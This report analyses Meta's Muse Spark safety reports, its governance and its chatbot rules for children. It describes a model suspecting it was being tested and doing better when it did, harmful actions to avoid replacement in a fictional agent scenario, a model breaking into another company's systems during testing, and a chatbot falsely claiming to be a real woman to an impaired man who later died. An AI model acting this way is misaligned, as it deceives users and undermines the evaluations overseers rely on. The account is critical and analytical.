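Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated the first Muse model high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and moderate or lower for hacking and loss of control. The model scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta could not rule out that it would substantially help an attacker.

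With safeguards, the deployed system refused 98.0% of the BioTIER requests and 99.4% of a set about chemical agents, compared with 75.4% and 88.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta also monitored users for persistent attempts at misuse and rated the residual risk as moderate or lower. This is reasonably strong evidence of safety for a chatbot inside Meta's own apps. But Meta did not fully assess whether the model could help a well-funded group create a new biological agent. It thought the model might pose similar risks in that case, and put off the full assessment until a future release called for it.

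Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a common hacking test, on the first attempt, but none of the full attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside security-testing company Irregular, similarly reports that the model was competent at single steps but could not reliably combine them into a complete attack.

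A version that reasons for longer received the same ratings in June, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Meta did not test hostile retraining on either model, reasoning that users did not have the weights. That was reasonable for closed models, but it means neither set of results can support a decision to publish weights.

Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, was the first that outside developers could build into their own software. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again gives a high rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for hacking. The Cybench score had risen to 92.9%. The model still completed only 0.5% of the attack scenarios, against 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Meta was being cautious about a model weaker at hacking than one already on sale. After safeguards,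 Meta rated every risk moderate or lower. In one test, attackers seeking hacking help succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 39.1% for GPT-5.5.

Meta also held back the highest reasoning setting of Muse Spark 1.3 at the model's September launch until it had finished additional safety tests, according to the company's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

Muse Spark Open was the hardest case, because Meta could not withdraw the model after releasing it. In its announcement, Meta said the model had "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", but did not give its risk rating before safeguards. The open model is based on Muse Spark 1.2, which was probably high for chemical and biological risk, since Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 both were. Muse Spark was rated high despite its filtered training data, so filtering alone had not kept the risk below that level.

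If the open model also started at high risk, Meta needed safeguards that survive retraining to bring it down to moderate. The extra safety training counts only if it survives retraining. The model card, as quoted by Lambert, advises adding guardrails, but an attacker would ignore that advice. The case for release therefore depends on tests of retrained versions, and the announcement mentions none.

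Meta published detailed results in the model card but said the full evaluation report would come "soon". Version 2 calls for a prompt update when a closed model becomes open, and otherwise for reports "in a timely manner", which allows for a delay. The first Muse Spark report is dated 20 days after the model's launch. If a model's weights are published before its report, the report can only inform later decisions.

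### A model that knew it was being tested

All these ratings depend on the model behaving in tests as it will in use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined Muse Spark before its release and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often stated in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. A model that can recognise tests might behave well only during them.

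Meta followed up by searching the model's written reasoning for such remarks. On public tests of its behaviour, the model voiced suspicion in an average of 17.6% of cases, compared with 1.0% on Meta's private tests. Meta suggested that the model had read about the public tests during training, or that the private ones were more realistic. Meta then compared answers in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it did not.

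On three of 20 evaluations, Muse Spark did clearly better when it suspected a test. For instance, it correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions 82% of the time when it was suspicious, against 57% otherwise. Meta released the model anyway because none of the three evaluations concerned dangerous abilities or had affected the launch decision. On the tests of dangerous abilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested, and Meta did not find sufficient evidence that it was deliberately underperforming.

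This defence is fair for the chemical and biological rating, which rested on what the model could do and on whether the whole system refused. It is weaker for loss of control, where Meta also relied on tests of how the model tends to behave. Meta acknowledged that a model may act on its suspicion without writing it down, and that Meta's comparison could not establish cause. The questions that made the model suspicious may simply have been easier to answer well.

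One of those behavioural tests, Agentic Misalignment, makes the model an agent inside a fictional company and checks whether it will do harm, for example to avoid being replaced. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta's example of an acceptable limit in version 2 is 50%, which offers little protection because a model that misbehaves almost half the time can still pass. Meta published that limit on the day it launched Muse Spark, so it may have known the score when it chose the number.

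Muse Spark 1.1 took harmful actions in 1.1% of cases. That could be a real improvement, but the scenarios are public, and a model may do better because it recognises them. The new model also scored 55.1% on tests of how well it understands its own situation, up from 29.3%. Private and more realistic tests would help to show whether the model behaves better or is just better at recognising tests.

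### The break-in during a test

During a later test that Irregular ran, Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democratic senator from Delaware, questioned Meta about the incident.

The break-in exposed a gap in the framework. Most of the procedure concerns what happens after release, but this harm came from testing, and testers often use models with few safeguards so they can measure the full danger. In Version 2, Meta lists AI systems getting past the boundaries set for them as an "emerging" risk. Emerging risks have no thresholds yet because Meta considers the methods for measuring them immature. A model could therefore be rated moderate or lower for loss of control and still escape from a badly isolated test. Better isolation would reduce that danger whatever the model's rating.

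### Who decides

Two people hold most of the authority under version 2. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk set the risk rating before safeguards are taken into account, and either can ask for more tests or safeguards. Deployment needs approval from the chief AI officer, Wang, who also supervises the director and leads the division that builds the models. Legal, policy and compliance staff take part in the review, and a separate internal team periodically checks risk management, but version 2 gives none of them a veto over a release.

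Version 2 protects employees who report in good faith that Meta has broken its own rules, and lets them report anonymously. But every report ultimately goes to the internal team, the chief AI officer and the director, so a complaint about a release decision would reach the people who made that decision.

Stronger oversight by the board would help. In version 2 the board has only general oversight of products and compliance. In August 2026 Meta said it would give its independent directors authority over the safety criteria for future models, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. Meta's October announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention the directors, so it is unclear whether they had the new authority by then. Even with it, they would not control releases, since Wang could still decide whether a particular model met the criteria.

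### Outside grades

Two organisations have graded the safety practices of Meta and its competitors. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta an F in its first AI Safety Index, in December 2024, and a D in both 2025 editions. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI led with a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep very capable AI under control. SaferAI, a French organisation that rates how companies manage risk, gave Meta 22% in July 2025, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind at 20% and behind Anthropic at 35%. It rated every company's risk management as weak or worse.

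These grades predate version 2 and the Muse reports. Meta has since published much more about its tests, named the people responsible and added protection for whistleblowers. These changes should count in its favour, but the concentration of authority in the division that builds the models should count against it.

### Meta's position on binding rules

Only a law could stop Meta from rewriting its framework whenever it likes. The company has opposed several of the main attempts to impose one, usually in defence of open models or American competitiveness. In March 2024, it told a US government agency that open release involves a trade-off between risk and reward, and that it was "not dogmatic" about releasing models openly (Meta, 2024). It also argued that the United States would lead in technology for decades if developers around the world built on American models.

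Later that year Meta opposed California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Meta argued that no company could publish weights if it might be liable for what strangers did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A developer cannot supervise every modified copy, which supports Meta's objection but is also why open release is risky. Some liability would give developers a reason to test retrained versions of a model before publishing its weights.

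In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. The code's safety chapter calls for a risk framework and a report on each of the most capable models, much as version 2 of Meta's own framework does. The main difference is that signatories submit these documents to a regulator, which can question them.

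In August and September 2025 Meta also set up two political committees to support state candidates who favour the AI industry, one for California and one for other states, and committed tens of millions of dollars to them. It said that inconsistent state laws threatened American innovation and investment. A single federal law would address the inconsistency, but the changes Zuckerberg sought in August 2026 went beyond consistency and included fewer restrictions on the use of data and on distillation. eWeek reported that he considered looser restrictions necessary for American open models to compete.

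## The chatbot rules on children and what followed

Meta's framework covers only catastrophic risk, so separate internal rules govern what its chatbots may say in ordinary conversation. Most people use these chatbots inside apps they already have. Meta AI, the general assistant, is available in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and as a separate app. AI characters are chatbots with a name, a picture and a personality. Meta made the early ones itself, some with celebrities, and in July 2024 it began letting American users build their own with a tool called AI Studio.

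Meta opened these products to users aged 13 and over. Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, but that figure does not show how many were teenagers or how many talked to characters. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2025), a group of senators wrote that over 60% of American teenagers used the platforms that carry the chatbots. That share includes teenagers who had access to the chatbots but may not have used them.

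Zuckerberg saw a large market in companionship because most people have fewer friends than they would like. He said in April 2025 that chatbots would "probably" not replace human relationships but would add to people's social lives once the stigma faded, according to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025).

### What the content standards allowed

On 14 August 2025, weeks after Meta set up its new laboratory, the journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed the chatbot rules in Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025). The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and defined which responses staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

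The standards set a minimum for chatbot responses and were not meant to describe ideal ones. A contractor who saw a response of a kind marked "acceptable" in training had no reason to mark it as a failure, but the label was not an instruction for the chatbot to respond that way.

These rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, and the document gave sample lines for romantic role play with a minor. A chatbot could also praise a child's body, and one example was a reply to an eight-year-old. It could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but that limit did not mention teenagers aged 13 to 17, and it did not rule out romantic attention to younger children.

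The medical rules had a similar weakness. They barred Meta AI from giving definitive health advice with words such as "I recommend", but allowed a chatbot to tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, though either wording could mislead a patient. The standards also let Meta AI write false stories about real people if it added that they were untrue. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people for characteristics such as race, and included a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people as an example of an acceptable response.

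Meta was stricter about sexual images of celebrities, which it did not allow even with a disclaimer. It told staff that its chatbots should refuse a request for a naked image of Taylor Swift, and suggested answering a request for a topless one with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Horwitz that a company producing troubling material is different from a company letting a user post it. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users write, but it is unsettled whether that protection covers the output of their own chatbots.

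### How the passages got into the rules

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked. He said Meta's policies already banned content that sexualises children, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the updated document, so outsiders could not check the correction.

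The document contained several examples of the same kind, and they were still there in August 2025, even though *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in April that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the passages were approved by mistake. Reviewers may approve a 200-page document without reading every example, and each department may assume that another has checked the difficult parts.

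Better evidence came from a child safety lawsuit against Meta by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. In January 2026 the court made public internal Meta messages that the state had obtained, which Reuters described in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Two years earlier Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, had written that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, worried that teenagers might come to use the companions mainly for sexual conversation.

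In a February 2024 message, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romances with under-age characters. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he also wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed". In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls, and that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use. One said the staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off.

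Stone accused the state of picking documents to give a false picture, and pointed out that even these showed Zuckerberg asking for limits. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing, so the evidence about his views is second-hand. But Stone's defence does not account for the rules. A policy of blocking explicit talk for younger teenagers while leaving romance open to minors is close to what the content standards said, so the romantic passages seem more likely to have followed from a product decision than to have slipped past the reviewers.

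That reading also fits what two people told Reuters in 2025. They said Zuckerberg had scolded product managers the year before for moving too cautiously on companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

On the same day, Reuters published a second investigation, into the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey who had suffered a stroke years earlier and was cognitively impaired. He had exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a variant of a chatbot character that Meta had created with Kendall Jenner. In March 2025 he set out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train and meet her. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick and injured his head and neck. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) dates the fall to 25 March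 and his death to 28 March.

His family gave Reuters the transcripts, in which the chatbot repeatedly assured Wongbandue that it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and supplied an address. These messages very likely led him to travel, since he was on his way to meet the character when he fell. It is harder to say how far the chatbot caused his death. He might have fallen on any hurried walk, and his poor health may have made him more likely both to believe the messages and to fall.

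Meta put "AI" under the character's name and opened the chat with a notice that AI generated the messages, but new messages pushed the notice off the screen, according to Newser's *In Facebook's Chats, the 'Darker Side' of AI Emerges* (2025). Wongbandue's daughter Julie thought he would probably have doubted that anyone was waiting for him if the chatbot had not insisted that it was real. Nobody can test that, but a notice at the top of a chat is a weak safeguard if the chatbot then contradicts it.

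The content standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Meta declined to discuss the death or to say why it allowed such claims. It said only that Big sis Billie was not Jenner and did not claim to be her.

### What officials demanded

The day after the Reuters reports, Senator Hawley, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak two years earlier, opened an investigation by the Senate subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. In a letter of 15 August, Hawley (2025) told Meta to preserve its records. He asked it to provide, by 19 September, every draft of the standards, the rules for enforcing them, reviews and incident reports about minors, Meta's public and regulatory statements, and documents showing who had decided to change the passages. Such a letter is a request, although the Senate can back one with a subpoena.

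Hawley also signed the senators' letter of 19 August with the Democrat Brian Schatz, the Republican Katie Britt and others (Chalfant, 2025, *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*). Later that month, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. The letter had no legal force, but attorneys general can sue under state consumer protection laws, and many were already suing Meta over its social networks.

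The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had more immediate power, ordered seven companies in September to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, so two of the seven orders went to Meta's businesses. The companies had 45 days to reply, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The orders are part of a study, not a prosecution. Such studies can be slow, and the FTC ordered an earlier one on social media companies in December 2020 but didn't publish its report until September 2024.

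Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing the following week. Zuckerberg declined to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. Three parents described harm to their children, but the children had used Character.AI and ChatGPT, so the testimony was evidence about the risks of companion chatbots in general, not about how Meta's had behaved.

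Two days later Hawley sent Meta a longer list of questions, due on 17 October. Some of the answers would be very useful to anyone judging the product, such as how many users were under 18, how long they spent with the chatbots after 10 p.m., and how often someone entered a birth date that made them under 13 and changed it to an older one within an hour. Meta handed over some materials, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta's AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*. But the internal messages about Zuckerberg became public through New Mexico's lawsuit, in which the state could use a court's power to obtain evidence.

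In October 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors, require age checks and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed that month, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors, which may not cover teenagers who have lied about their age. People harmed by a violation can sue.

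Meta's large court cases of 2026 mostly concerned its social networks. In March a New Mexico jury penalized Meta $375 million for harm to children on the platforms, according to *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. The terms in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) include time limits and an independent auditor but do not mention chatbots. They do require better detection of users under 18, which could also help Meta apply its chatbot rules.

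Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern". Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected states to put more pressure on chatbot developers.

### What Meta changed for teenagers

At the end of August 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid romantic conversations with them. It also limited which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced controls that would let parents block the characters, though not the Meta AI assistant.

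In January 2026, before those controls arrived, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready. The announcement came a week before a trial in Los Angeles over the effects of Meta's apps on children. The suspension covered anyone who had given a birth date that made them under 18, and people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software identified as likely teenagers, according to Fine Day Radio's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*. This was a much stronger measure than retraining, because teenagers can't get a character to break its rules if they can't open it, but it works only if Meta gets the user's age right.

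Teenagers kept access to the assistant, which is defensible because chatbots are useful for studying and finding information, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* argued. But teenagers can confide in an assistant just as they can in a character, so the quality of its answers still matters.

In July 2026 Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager discussed suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. Mangalam (2026), in *Meta AI will bring parents into the loop when teens mention self-harm*, reported that people would also review sensitive conversations. Human review should catch some false alarms. An alert could bring help quickly, but some teenagers may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know about the alerts, and a few are in distress partly because of a parent.

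On 5 October 2026 Meta extended parental supervision to the Meta AI app worldwide, more than two and a half years after its staff had asked for parental controls. Parents can restrict the app's use and see which topics their child has asked about in the past seven days (CoRRiENTE, *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に*, 2026). They cannot read the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). This leaves teenagers some privacy, but parents cannot tell from a list of topics whether the chatbot answered well.

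Outside testing has only partly shown whether the changes work. In November 2025 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab published tests of Meta AI and three rivals in conversations about teenagers' mental health. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide in short exchanges. In longer, more realistic conversations they often missed signs of illness, and the testers advised teenagers not to use any of the four for mental health support. The tests came after Meta's first round of retraining but before the suspension of AI characters and the alerts to parents.
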